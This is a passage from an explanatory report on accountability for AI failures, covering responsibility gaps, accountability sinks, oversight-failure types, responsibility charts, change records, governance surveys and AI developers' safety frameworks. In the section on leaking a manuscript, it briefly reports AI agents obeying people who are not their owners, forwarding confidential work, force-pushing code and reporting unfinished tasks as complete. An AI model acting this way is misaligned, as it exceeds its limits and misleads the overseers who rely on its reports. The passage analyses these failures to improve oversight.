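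Contracts are probably most useful for sharing information, where the Act leaves the most to the companies. Article 25 already requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In its own contract, a bank could also ask for error rates for different groups of applicants, notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, and access to the logs on the vendor's servers. In return, it could promise to tell the vendor before choosing a cut-off outside the tested range. The head of lending would then have had to tell the vendor before lowering the cut-off to 10%, and the vendor couldn't have said that it didn't know.

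## Tracing a failure to someone who must answer

The translator in the lending case could at least question two companies, one that lowered the cut-off and one that knew about the error. Some philosophers think other harms involving AI leave nobody to question, even when the records are complete. If they are right, no division of duties between companies will close every accountability gap.

### The dispute over responsibility gaps

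Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. He argued that an ordinary product's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the product will do. Someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

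A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this division. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody at the factory could have predicted its behaviour. Some mistakes are also unavoidable, because such a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias thought that society would not give these machines up, and that it would be unjust to blame people for behaviour they could not control. He called the cases in which nobody can justly be blamed the responsibility gap.

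In a footnote, he conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but he called this a different point. It is the main point for built-in oversight, because a company that cannot predict each trip can still decide how long the lift may keep someone waiting before it alerts a person, and whether to sell it without any such limit.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. He therefore rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who want to bridge it.

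Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of this disagreement to an older one. On one view, facts about a person, such as what they knew and controlled, settle whether they are responsible, and other people's reactions are at best a guide to those facts. On the rival view, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, the practice of holding one another responsible, including reactions such as resentment, comes first. They found nobody who held this second view and also believed in a responsibility gap. Tigard's flexible process fits the second view well.

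Existing practices can find someone to hold responsible after an AI failure, but not always the right person, because blaming the nearest operator is also a practice. This is a problem for the practice-based view. If practice alone settled who was responsible, the operators in Elish's crumple zones would be the right people to blame. Defenders usually reply that a reaction has to be fitting as well as common, since a society that blamed young children would still be making a mistake. But deciding whether blame fits an operator requires asking what he could see and change.

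### Accountability sinks

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, focus on the organisation that uses AI rather than on the machine. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost when a public body brings in AI. They argue that people create these sinks through decisions about the technology and the institution, such as buying a system that doesn't keep the records an investigator would need, and that AI does not make them inevitable. The belief that AI is unaccountable can be self-fulfilling, since an agency that expects an opaque system has little reason to demand a more transparent one.

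Dan Davies used a similar term, "accountability sinks", in his 2024 book about large organisations in general, *The Unaccountability Machine*. Either a rule book or a computer can become a sink when it separates the people who make decisions from those affected by them, so that complaints never reach anyone who could change the rule. Robodebt fits this description because the department went on averaging other people's income while tribunals corrected individual debts.

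Bureaucracies have always relieved their staff of some responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson describe a bargain in which civil servants give up much of their discretion and carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This is tolerable because civil servants answer to superiors, who answer to elected politicians. When a clerk says "I followed the rule," someone is still accountable if a person further up chose the rule and can defend it. A sink appears when the chain ends at the software and no person answers for the decision.

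Schmitz and Bryson would require clear and just lines of human accountability and ensure that staff can verify that an AI system is working correctly. They would also keep AI out of any role where it weakens an agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. They want any institution that permits an ethics sink to look plainly negligent, so that a claim that nobody was responsible would count as evidence against whoever designed the arrangement.

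For most of the failures described so far, this explanation is more convincing than Matthias's. Neither Robodebt's software nor the threshold of 40 involved any learning. Matthias still has a narrower point, because even a well-designed organisation will sometimes cause a harm that nobody could have predicted. Those cases need an account of responsibility without fault.

### Owing an explanation without being at fault

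Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) bases its account of who must answer for a harm on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable precaution runs over a child through bad luck. Blaming him would be unfair, but if the child's parents asked him about the accident, it would be callous to reply that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver owes them an answer. It can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident, and the parents are entitled to hear it from him even if they already know it.

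Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that type. He borrows "strict" from law, where strict liability allows a court to convict someone or make them pay without proof of fault. Strict answerability is milder, because the driver has to explain himself but escapes blame if he can show that he took care.

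The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has no judgement to reconsider. The driver also had no chance to respond to the danger in the seconds before the accident. Kiener replies that the driver could check his brakes and watch his speed long before he met the child, and that in taking those precautions he was already responding to the danger. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of what people owe each other after an accident, but he says the argument is not conclusive, and someone who thinks the driver owes the parents only sympathy can still reject it.

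Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, apply the idea to AI agents. A person who hands dozens of emails an hour to an agent gives up the chance to catch each mistake, but she has the earlier kind of opportunity whenever she sets, inspects or revises the agent's limits. After a harm, they would ask whether those limits protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the results as closely as the risks demanded. They would not ask whether she foresaw the particular email, because she delegated the work to stop looking at individual emails, and that question would produce a gap almost every time.

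The people whose interests the limits should have protected can demand an account from the person who must answer for the failure, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. She may be able to justify or excuse what happened. She may also be able to show that her role did not require her to guard against the harm, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these replies is true, she owes an acknowledgement or an apology.

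This covers the unpredictable harms that worried Matthias, but it gives the injured person little. "I set sensible limits and we were unlucky" may be a complete and honest answer, and Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. The account also provides only a moral right to ask, not a forum in Bovens's sense, so an organisation can ignore the question if nobody has the power to question it. Some philosophers would also object that a duty to explain is too weak to count as responsibility, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that blame is still appropriate when an inquiry finds fault. When it finds none, he thinks the critics have to show why anyone would need more than an answer.

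### Four ways to leak a manuscript

In Baum and colleagues' example, the AI secretary that declined meetings for the head of a research group also forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Suppose the manuscript belongs to a collaborator, who discovers that a rival has read it. Baum and colleagues distinguish four types of failure by the stage at which oversight broke down, and any of them could have caused this leak.

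| Type of failure | What goes wrong | How the manuscript leaks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The person in charge sets incomplete or unsuitable limits | The head wrote rules about meetings and journalists, but none about unpublished work | The head |
| Translation | The system does not take up the limits as she set them | She banned sharing unpublished work, but the software stored this as a block on files labelled "confidential", and the manuscript has no label | The provider |
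| Compliance | The system holds the right limits, but the agent breaks them | The software stored the ban correctly, but the agent sent the manuscript after the rival claimed to be a co-author | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the records against the limits | The agent may share drafts with "close colleagues". On Monday the log shows it sending them to near-strangers, nobody reads the log, and on Friday the rival gets a copy | The head if she skipped the log, or the provider if the log was unreadable |

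In the specification case, the head might have an excuse if nobody in her position would have thought of the missing rule. It is hard to argue that here, because confidentiality is an ordinary part of running a research group. Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write complete limits at the start, which is why they strongly emphasize revising them. Many of the coding agents' failures also belong in this row, because the agents broke rules that nobody had given them.

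A translation failure is easy to mistake for the user's error, since the head's instructions may look correct on her screen. It can also happen when she tightens a rule on Tuesday and the agent is still following the old one on Thursday. The provider might reply that its manual explained how the labels work. If it did, the head would also have to explain her part in the failure.

The force-push in the coding example was closest to a compliance failure, because the classifier had a rule against force-pushes and misapplied it. Baum and colleagues think the evidence is clearest for this type of failure. They cite tests in which Shapira and colleagues documented eleven ways deployed agents failed, such as obeying people who were not their owners and reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

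That evidence counts against the head as well as the provider. If agents are known to break their limits, she has to justify giving one access to other people's manuscripts. Baum and colleagues accept this and say that where people cannot properly oversee a system, the duty is to postpone using it. They suspect that current agents do not meet their requirements. For high-risk uses, that would rule out much of what organisations are now trying to do.

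Inspection failures let a small problem grow. In one version of the example, the agent forwards unpublished work about six times. As with the declined meetings, the head would notice the problem only if she read the forwards together.

The leaked email looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the limits the head wrote, the version the software stored, a log of what the agent did, and evidence of who read that log. An organisation that keeps only the agent's log can show that the manuscript was sent out, but not who should explain why.

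Even with all four records, some cases will stay unclear. Suppose the head had told the agent to "be discreet with unpublished work". The provider would call the result a specification failure because the instruction was vague, while the head would call it a compliance failure because any sensible assistant would have known what she meant. Agents built on language models accept vague instructions that older software would have rejected, so such disputes are likely to be common.

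### When three teams share the work

In each of these variants, the head sets the limits, puts them into force and is supposed to read the log herself. Baum and colleagues analyze responsibility only under this arrangement, although they think the oversight mechanism could accommodate several people.

Suppose a university buys the AI secretary for all its research groups. The IT team drafts the limits, which include "do not send unpublished work outside the university without permission". A research ethics committee approves the wording, taking "permission" to mean the authors' consent. The IT team meant permission from the group's head, and every head gave blanket permission by ticking a box during set-up. Some months later, internal auditors check a sample of forwarded files that includes the collaborator's manuscript. They find a recorded permission for each file and report full compliance.

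This is a specification failure because the limit was ambiguous. If one person had done everything, she would answer for it. Here, the IT team can say that the committee approved the wording, and the committee can say that it approved a stricter rule than the one IT built. The auditors can say that their job was to check the files against the rule, and the group's head can say that she ticked a box everyone had to tick. The four types identify the stage that failed, but several people worked at that stage.

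Splitting the work also makes inspection less useful. A person who reads her own agent's log compares it with what she meant, including things she never wrote down. Baum and colleagues consider this one of the main uses of inspection, since a head who sees manuscripts circulating may realise that she wanted a stricter rule than the one she wrote. The auditors cannot do this for the committee because they have only the wording, and every forwarded file complied with it. Even an auditor who felt uneasy about the tick box would have no authority to remove it.

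The whole account depends on an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which here was divided among three groups. The IT team could choose the wording but not approve it. The committee could reject the wording but never saw the agent at work, and the auditors saw its work only after the leak. One might argue that having part of the opportunity is enough to make a group answerable, because anyone could have asked what "permission" meant. That seems fair to the IT team and the committee, who dealt with each other before the launch, but less fair to the auditors.

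Kiener's version of the theory is particularly hard to apply to the auditors because it requires a person to have caused or contributed to the harm. He sets aside how that requirement works for failures to act, and most failures of oversight are failures to act. Thompson's test is more useful here because it covers omissions as well as acts that helped to cause the outcome.

Kiener also excludes backups that never had the chance to fail. In one of his examples, an owner's settings make an automated car speed up, and a faulty safety system would have done the same if the settings had not. In his view, only the owner answers for what happened. That may be right about one accident, but an investigator who stopped there would leave the faulty safety system in all the other cars.

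The university could answer as a single body, which would give the collaborator one place to go. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects group responsibility for the people who develop an AI system, because they are connected only by their work on the same machine, and they join, leave and change roles. This argument is strong against treating developers at several companies as one group, but weaker against three teams with the same employer. The university is a legal person, and it can change the rule and apologise for it. But it can explain the leak only if someone there still knows how the tick box came about.

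Finding an individual whose name is on the record would not be enough either. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a recruiter who signs off a shortlist ranked by an AI system. The firm can name her, and she could have overridden the ranking, but she never considered what the system counted as a "high performer". Walton argues that holding someone responsible when they have not exercised that kind of judgement is closer to scapegoating. The head who ticked the box is in much the same position, since the record shows that she permitted the rule, but she had no part in deciding what it meant.

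### Full answers from everyone

If parties who share responsibility each bear it in full, as Baum and colleagues hold, the IT team and the committee would each owe the collaborator a complete account, and the bank and the vendor would each owe one to the translator. The argument comes from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility cannot be divided like a pie. An excuse has to be about the person who offers it, and someone else's involvement does not show that she took care or had no chance to prevent the harm.

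Kiener illustrates this with another car. An engineer's software makes the car speed up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks the engineer and the owner must each answer for all of it, because no separate part of it can be assigned to either of them.

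If this is right, an organisation cannot reduce anyone's responsibility by involving more people. A fourth team at the university would also owe the collaborator an account, and the other three would owe no less than before. This is a good reply to the excuses in Longo's report on drone swarms, where everyone points to someone else's contribution.

Kiener acknowledges a dilemma. Holding everyone responsible is impractical, but singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. His list for one self-driving car includes software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and users. A collaborator whose manuscript was leaked is not going to question so many groups.

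A more serious objection is that if everyone will have to answer for the leak, each may expect someone else to prevent it, which is the shirking Sagan feared among guards. The experiments on shared checking suggest this is more likely when people watch the same thing at the same time than when they check in turn.

Kiener's account offers a partial answer. Everyone involved shares a general duty to guard against the harm, but each person also has specific duties based on their role. For instance, testers must try unusual situations, and interface designers must make the system's status clear. People who have their own task have less reason to assume that a colleague will do it. This works only if the tasks cover everything, and at the university nobody had the task of checking that the three teams meant the same thing by "permission".

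Kiener suggests that after a harm, it may be appropriate to first approach those who bear more responsibility. Being answerable is a yes-or-no matter, but the duty to answer can be stronger for someone who contributed more. Philosophers disagree about how to measure a contribution. If the test is whether the leak would have happened without a team's mistake, the IT team and the committee contributed equally, because either could have prevented it by asking one question.

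Alternatively, somebody can volunteer. The director of research, who approved the purchase, could tell the collaborator to bring every question to her. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener replies that she was already answerable, and that coming forward removes the injustice of singling her out. This helps the collaborator only if the director can get answers from the three teams. If she takes "full responsibility" and stops there, the teams never have to explain themselves, and the tick box will release the next manuscript too.

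## Assigning decision rights before a system is deployed

The three teams at the university did not discover that they had interpreted "permission" differently until a rival had the collaborator's manuscript. Someone could have found the problem before launch by asking who was allowed to make each decision and what each of those people would be able to see.

### Looking for gaps in the requirements

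Software teams usually write down what a system must do before they build or buy it, a stage called requirements engineering. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) add a search for accountability gaps to this stage. They compare how the system works with what each person around it is supposed to do, and turn every mismatch into a requirement.

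They first classify the system into one of four "system patterns", based on how often people can intervene in its work and how much those people can see of how it reaches its results.

| | People can see how it reaches results | People mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **People can intervene often** | Co-generation: a doctor and an assistant adjust a treatment plan together | Blind steering: a user keeps correcting a recommendation tool without knowing why it responds as it does |
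| **People can rarely intervene** | Review and approve: a person checks a finished report and its sources | Autonomous generation: the system summarises documents or supports decisions with little human input |

Mao and colleagues then describe each person's role by its authority (operational, supervisory or audit) and by whether the person controls the system, approves its output, monitors it or corrects it afterwards. Some combinations make little sense. For example, an auditor who controls the system is no longer independent of it. They keep five common roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor.

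The researchers name a typical gap for each of the twenty pairings of four patterns and five roles. For instance, an auditor of a review-and-approve system may find a breach but, like the university's auditors, have no power to act on it. Going through every pairing matters more than the names of the gaps, because it makes a team consider people it might otherwise have forgotten.

### The paralegal and the senior lawyer

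Mao and colleagues use the example of an imaginary law firm whose AI assistant reads draft contracts, flags risky clauses and proposes revisions. Nobody can steer the assistant while it works, and its suggestions are plausible but hard to trace to a legal rule or precedent. The assistant therefore belongs under autonomous generation. The analysts also record that the work is sensitive, since a small mistake in a contract can be expensive.

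The paralegal is a reviewer because she approves or modifies each suggestion. She has the authority to approve a revision but not the evidence to judge it, which Mao and colleagues call an accountability gap. For example, if the assistant proposes deleting a limit on liability because it is "unenforceable", she can tell little more than that the sentence reads well.

To close this gap, they require the assistant to show its sources, its confidence and a short summary of its reasoning with each revision. The paralegal must check that the evidence supports the change before she approves it. The sources are probably the most useful of the three, because she can look up a cited case herself. A wrong suggestion can still come with high confidence and a fluent explanation.

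A senior lawyer supervises the whole process but rarely looks at an AI assistant's individual suggestions, which makes him a coordinator. He can't see how the assistant produces them, and nobody has decided whether he is accountable for its behaviour. Mao and colleagues call this an ownership gap. They propose that the assistant log its reasoning and sources for every clause, and that the lawyer audit the logs periodically.

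That gives him information, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for acting on it. If his audit shows that the assistant keeps misreading liability clauses, none of the four requirements gives him or anyone else the power to act. A fifth could state that the senior lawyer decides which types of clause the assistant may revise, and can withdraw permission for any type the same day. The partners would then know whom to ask if the assistant was still revising liability clauses after the audit.

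### Testing the method

Mao and colleagues tested their method on 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. The others were software engineers, quantitative analysts and early-career researchers. Each participant wrote oversight requirements for two imaginary hospital systems, one that helped doctors plan treatment and one that sent patients automated summaries after they went home. They used a standard method for one system and the same method with the added gap analysis for the other. Two outside experts rated the documents from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced each one.

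| Quality of the requirements | Standard method | With gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Links between gaps, roles and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Fit with the expected format | 4.21 | 4.58 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceable reasoning from step to step | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The participants liked the new method. When asked whether it was better overall, they gave an average rating of 4.33, where 5 meant strong agreement. It took them about a minute and a half longer than the standard method's 29 minutes, and some found it hard to learn.

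The experts saw almost no difference in completeness, although the participants thought their work was more complete. This is disappointing because a method for finding gaps should find some that people would otherwise miss. The gains were in how clearly the documents connected one thing to another. The paper describes everyone using the standard method before this one, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

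Nobody built either system, so the study can't show whether better requirements prevent harm or make it easier to identify who should be held accountable for it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method on industrial projects, and that an organisation with transparent documents can still shift liability for AI errors onto its reviewers.

### Responsibility charts

Many organisations already use a simpler tool, the responsibility chart, often called a RACI matrix after its four categories: responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Each row is an activity, and each person or post gets a letter for their role in it. Responsible people do the work, which several may share. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes the accountable person as a single individual with "yes or no authority" over the activity. Consulted people give their views beforehand,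 and informed people hear about the result.

These charts fail in several familiar ways, one of which is involving too many roles in a decision. *AAGATE* (2025), a design for governing AI agents, assigns a letter to all ten roles in the row for defining levels of risk. Only one is accountable, as the rules of the chart require, but five others must be consulted. Real organisations often make more than one party accountable. ASTP (2025), the US government's office for health technology policy, reported that three-quarters of hospitals had multiple entities accountable for evaluating predictive AI. According to Healthcare Dive, a quarter named four or more. The hospitals may have divided the work sensibly, with one committee checking accuracy and another checking bias. But if a tool starts missing sick patients, each entity could reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

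An AI system can have several "owners". *Generative Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Schmitt and Grauer, 2026) identifies five governance roles across eight organisations, and three of them are owners, one each for the technology, the business use and the knowledge. Rehan Kausar, an AI executive who works with regulated financial firms, writes in *AI Governance Roles* (2026) that when he asks senior leaders who owns a system, they most often name a committee.

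A chart can also name one person who has no power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says of governance councils that one which "can recommend but not decide is a committee". The best figures on this come from *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026), a survey of senior managers at 351 organisations in six regions. It asked how much authority each organisation's most senior AI governance role has, and 285 gave a usable answer.

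| Authority of the most senior role | Organisations | Share of the 285 |
|---|---|---|
| Can approve or veto AI systems | 58 | 20% |
| Advises, with some influence | 113 | 40% |
| Handles documentation or compliance only | 56 | 20% |
| Symbolic | 39 | 14% |
| Respondent not sure | 19 | 7% |

About one organisation in five had given the role a veto. Of 282 respondents, 79 did not know whom the role reported to, although the researchers had chosen people who were supposed to understand their organisation's governance. The sample is not representative, because the researchers looked for organisations that used AI or were recruiting for governance posts, and asked respondents to pass the survey on. The figures may well make organisations in general look better than they are.

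Charts also go out of date. Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and a chart drawn up before that change would have described a safeguard that no longer existed.

A less obvious weakness is that a chart shows who is accountable for an activity but not to whom. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points this out in its own chart, where outside bodies such as regulators have no accountable or consulted entries, even though every record is ultimately for them. In Bovens's terms, the chart lists the actors but not the forum they answer to. An organisation can fix this by adding a column, or a sentence under the chart, that names who will question each accountable person and how often.

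### A chart for the payment firm

Most published charts cover the development of an AI system, with rows for data, testing and documentation. Built-in oversight needs rows for the decisions that change what the system may do. *HADA* (2025), a design for aligning AI agents with an organisation's goals, partly does this. Its chart for a loan-decision tool includes a row for setting the target the tool optimises. *HADA* presents its allocation as an illustration because roles differ between organisations, and this chart for the payment firm is also an illustration.

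| Decision | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed | Power the accountable person needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits before launch | Analyst | Finance director | Operator, vendor | Auditor | To delay or refuse the launch |
| Changing a threshold | Analyst | Finance director | Operator, owner of the second check | Auditor | To reject or reverse the change |
| Granting an exception | Operator | Analyst | Nobody | Finance director, monthly | To cancel any exception |
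| Reading the logs | Operator | Analyst | Nobody | Finance director, monthly | To see released payments as well as held ones |
| Stopping the system | Operator on duty | Operator on duty | Nobody | Analyst, finance director, vendor | To stop all payments without asking |

The last column is an addition to the standard chart. A firm can easily assign someone a letter without giving them the power that goes with it, and filling in the column forces the firm to check that the power exists. If the analyst cannot open the records of released payments, the firm has to give her access or take her name off the row.

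An exception here could be exempting a long-standing supplier from the second check. The analyst has to answer for the total number of exemptions because forty of them can weaken the check as much as a higher threshold would, even though each one concerns a single supplier and so looks like an operator's decision.

Only the operator appears in the last row because an emergency stop must be quick to be useful. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) allows three roles to trigger a stop, with one of them accountable. Allowing three is sensible, since one person may be asleep. But the paper's chart also lists the business owner as someone to consult, which could delay the stop by minutes. At the payment firm, restarting would be a separate decision for the finance director, who would have time to ask questions by then. The firm would also have to promise not to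 punish the operator for a reasonable false alarm, or he may hesitate to use the power.

The AAM/5C chart deliberately breaks the rule of one accountable person per decision when a new policy needs approval. The person who defines the system's aims and an auditor of its policies must both sign before the policy takes effect. This makes it harder for one person to loosen a control unnoticed. But each signatory may also rely on the other to check the change, so the firm would have to specify what each signature vouches for. One might confirm that the change serves the business, and the other that someone has tested it.

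The finance director could become a bottleneck for the decisions in his two rows. If he receives thirty proposed changes a week, he will probably start approving them with little review, as developers do with permission prompts. PwC (2025) warns of a similar problem with committees that review every AI system. The director could let the analyst set the threshold anywhere from 35 to 45 on her own and require his approval only for changes outside that range.

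### The change record

The chart shows who may change a threshold, but not whether anyone did or why. The firm therefore also needs a change record, with a short entry for every change to a limit, threshold or default. When the analyst wants to raise her threshold because the firm has bought a second check, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Hold payments that score 50 or more, instead of 40 or more |
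| Proposed by | The analyst, 3 February |
| Reason | The operator takes more than a day to clear his queue |
| Evidence | In a test on 1,000 past frauds, the first check would miss 200 instead of 100. Nobody has tested the second check on those 200 |
| Consulted | The operator agrees. The owner of the second check asks for a test first |
| Approved by | Not yet approved |
| Review date | One month after approval, or after any update to either model |
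| How to reverse it | Restore 40 on the settings page. The operator can do this |

The second sentence under "Evidence" matters most. With the figures used earlier, the missing test would show that raising the threshold increases the number of frauds the firm pays from 60 to 120. The finance director might still approve the change if the queue were costing the firm more than the frauds, but he could no longer say he thought two checks must be safer than one.

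*LAAF*, the framework for applications built on large language models, likewise treats the choice of a threshold as an accountability decision and calls for a written justification. In its example, a system compares a clinical answer with medical guidelines and finds support for three of the answer's four claims, a score of 0.75. The threshold is 0.85, so the answer goes to a person for review. If someone lowered the threshold to 0.7, the same answer would pass with its unsupported claim. A doctor who later asked why nobody had reviewed it would need to know who lowered the threshold and why, so *LAAF* recommends making every configuration change traceable to a named individual.

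Some changes start outside the organisation, such as when a vendor updates its model or a bank changes the format of its payment files. Nobody at the firm decided on these changes, but they may alter what the threshold of 40 means. The record therefore needs an entry for them too, naming whoever decided that the old threshold was still acceptable. *LAAF* notes that customers usually can't compel a model provider to notify them of updates, so the firm may have to rely on its contract, or on running the same test invoices every week to see whether the scores change.

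Staff changes belong in the record for the same reason. If the analyst leaves in May, nobody will be assigned to do her reviews when they fall due. A firm can keep its chart current by asking, in every entry, whether the people named on the relevant row still hold those posts and powers.

The review date is the easiest field to ignore, since nothing breaks when it passes. The firm could instead make the new threshold expire on that date unless someone has reviewed it. The software would then go back to 40 and the operator's queue would grow again, which someone would notice. This works only where the old setting is the safer one.

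### How many organisations have assigned these decisions

Surveys suggest that many organisations have named someone to lead on responsible AI, but far fewer have settled the details of the role. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* reports that 40.8% of North American organisations and 27.5% of European ones had such a lead, and that there were few algorithmic auditors in any region.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) polled people who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy, whose professional association is ISACA. It found that 38% of organisations had a comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Asked who would be ultimately responsible for AI, 28% of respondents named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% did not know. Organisations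 can properly give different answers, but the share of respondents who did not know is worrying.

The answers about stopping a system were worse. More than half of respondents (56%) did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Some organisations may have a process that the respondent doesn't know about, but it would be of little help in an emergency, because respondents are probably the people their colleagues would call.

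Assigning decision rights is more urgent with AI agents because they act without waiting for approval. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise*, and 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing agents. According to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*, the others lack, among other things, clear boundaries between the decisions agents may make alone and those that need a person's approval.

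Some evidence links naming an owner to better practice. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and scored each on the consultancy's own scale of maturity in responsible AI. Organisations with clear ownership averaged 2.6, and those without a clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. However, governance is one of the five areas the scale measures, so an organisation may gain points simply for having an owner. Organisations that take AI risks seriously may also be more likely both to appoint an owner and to do well in the other four areas.

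### Argued for more often than measured

Academic research does not fill this gap. *LAAF* is also a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability in applications of large language models, selected from 4,512 records in five databases and published between January 2022 and March 2026. It concludes that researchers have argued for most accountability mechanisms rather than measured them. Only 28 of the studies scored high on the review's combined test of rigour, reproducibility and contribution, and 23 were purely conceptual.

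The evidence is strongest for tools close to the model, such as logging or checking an answer against documents. It is weaker for human oversight and governance, where legal duties are reportedly most specific. Studies of oversight mostly use simulations and rarely measure how often people override a system in real deployments. Many call for a human in the loop without stating what that person reviews, what information they have, or what authority they have to overrule the system. A responsibility chart would at least have to specify that authority.

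The review acknowledges that its own four-layer architecture is also untested. The architecture assumes that a person reads each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't yet fit agents. The review's search also left out most preprints and ended before several of the 2026 experiments on coding agents appeared. In one of those experiments, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch. This experiment comes closest to testing a decision made in advance. It is good evidence for writing limits down, but neither it nor any other study described here tested whether it helps to name the person who wrote them.

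*LAAF* proposes two measures that would come closer, which are whether human review alters outputs and whether incidents lead to a recorded change in the system. An organisation that keeps change records could start measuring the second on its own. If the payment firm reviewed fifty threshold changes in a year and reversed none, its analyst may have excellent judgement, or the reviews may be a formality. The finance director could find out by picking five of the changes and asking the analyst what evidence would have led her to reverse each one.

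## Independent checks on those who build and run the oversight

The finance director can pick five threshold changes and question the analyst about them, but he approved most of those changes himself. The firm's chart lists the auditor only as someone to inform. If the director has been approving changes with little thought, just to keep the queue short, nobody at the firm has the job of finding out and telling the board.

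### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies usually handle this problem with the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in a 2013 position paper. In a larger version of the payment firm, the analyst, the operator and their managers would be responsible for the fraud risk, because their daily decisions raise or lower it. A separate risk team would set policy, such as how many released payments to sample each month, and challenge decisions that looked unsafe. Internal auditors would examine both groups' work and report to the board. When the analyst proposed raising her threshold to 50, a risk manager would ask for the missing test of the second check. An auditor might later find that the risk manager had stopped asking for such tests.

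Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The researchers and engineers who build an AI system, and their managers, would be responsible for its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would tell the board whether these arrangements worked. Schuett thought this could expose risks that nobody was covering and give the board information about the company that did not come from its managers.

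His later paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), focuses on the auditors, who could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that they slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practices. That last condition is hard to meet at an AI company, where the people who best understand a safety test are often those who wrote it.

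The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose complaints also led to the regime for named senior managers, concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability. It found that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money, and that much of the work had become box-ticking. Layered checks have a similar problem, since each group relaxes because another group exists.

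The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the "three lines of defense" model in 2020 and dropped the word "defense" from its name. The revision makes clear that managers remain responsible for risk even when specialists help them. It also describes roles instead of departments, so one person may both run a system and help oversee its risks. Only the internal auditors must be independent of management.

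The revision deals reasonably well with blurred ownership, since the analyst could no longer say that fraud was the risk team's problem. It does much less about false comfort, and it may weaken challenge by letting companies combine the first two roles. If a risk manager's pay depends on the finance director's opinion of her, a more careful description of her role won't make her more likely to contradict him.

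De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that organisations can't rely on exhaustive verification, citing a mathematical result on how hard it is to decide whether a sequence of collective decisions can end in an outcome for which no individual is responsible. They propose that each part of the control system produce its own records for internal audit, but they have not tested their design in live use.

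### Who decides at the AI companies

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. These thresholds work like the payment firm's threshold of 40, except that deciding whether a model has reached one takes a good deal of judgement. The companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version it describes.

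| Framework | Who decides | Who can object or overrule | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can report breaches anonymously to the officer, or to a director if the report concerns the officer | The decision, before the company goes ahead. A trust that elects some directors also receives it |
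| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The advisory group cannot block a decision, but the board can reverse it | A board committee on safety and security can review decisions and demand information |
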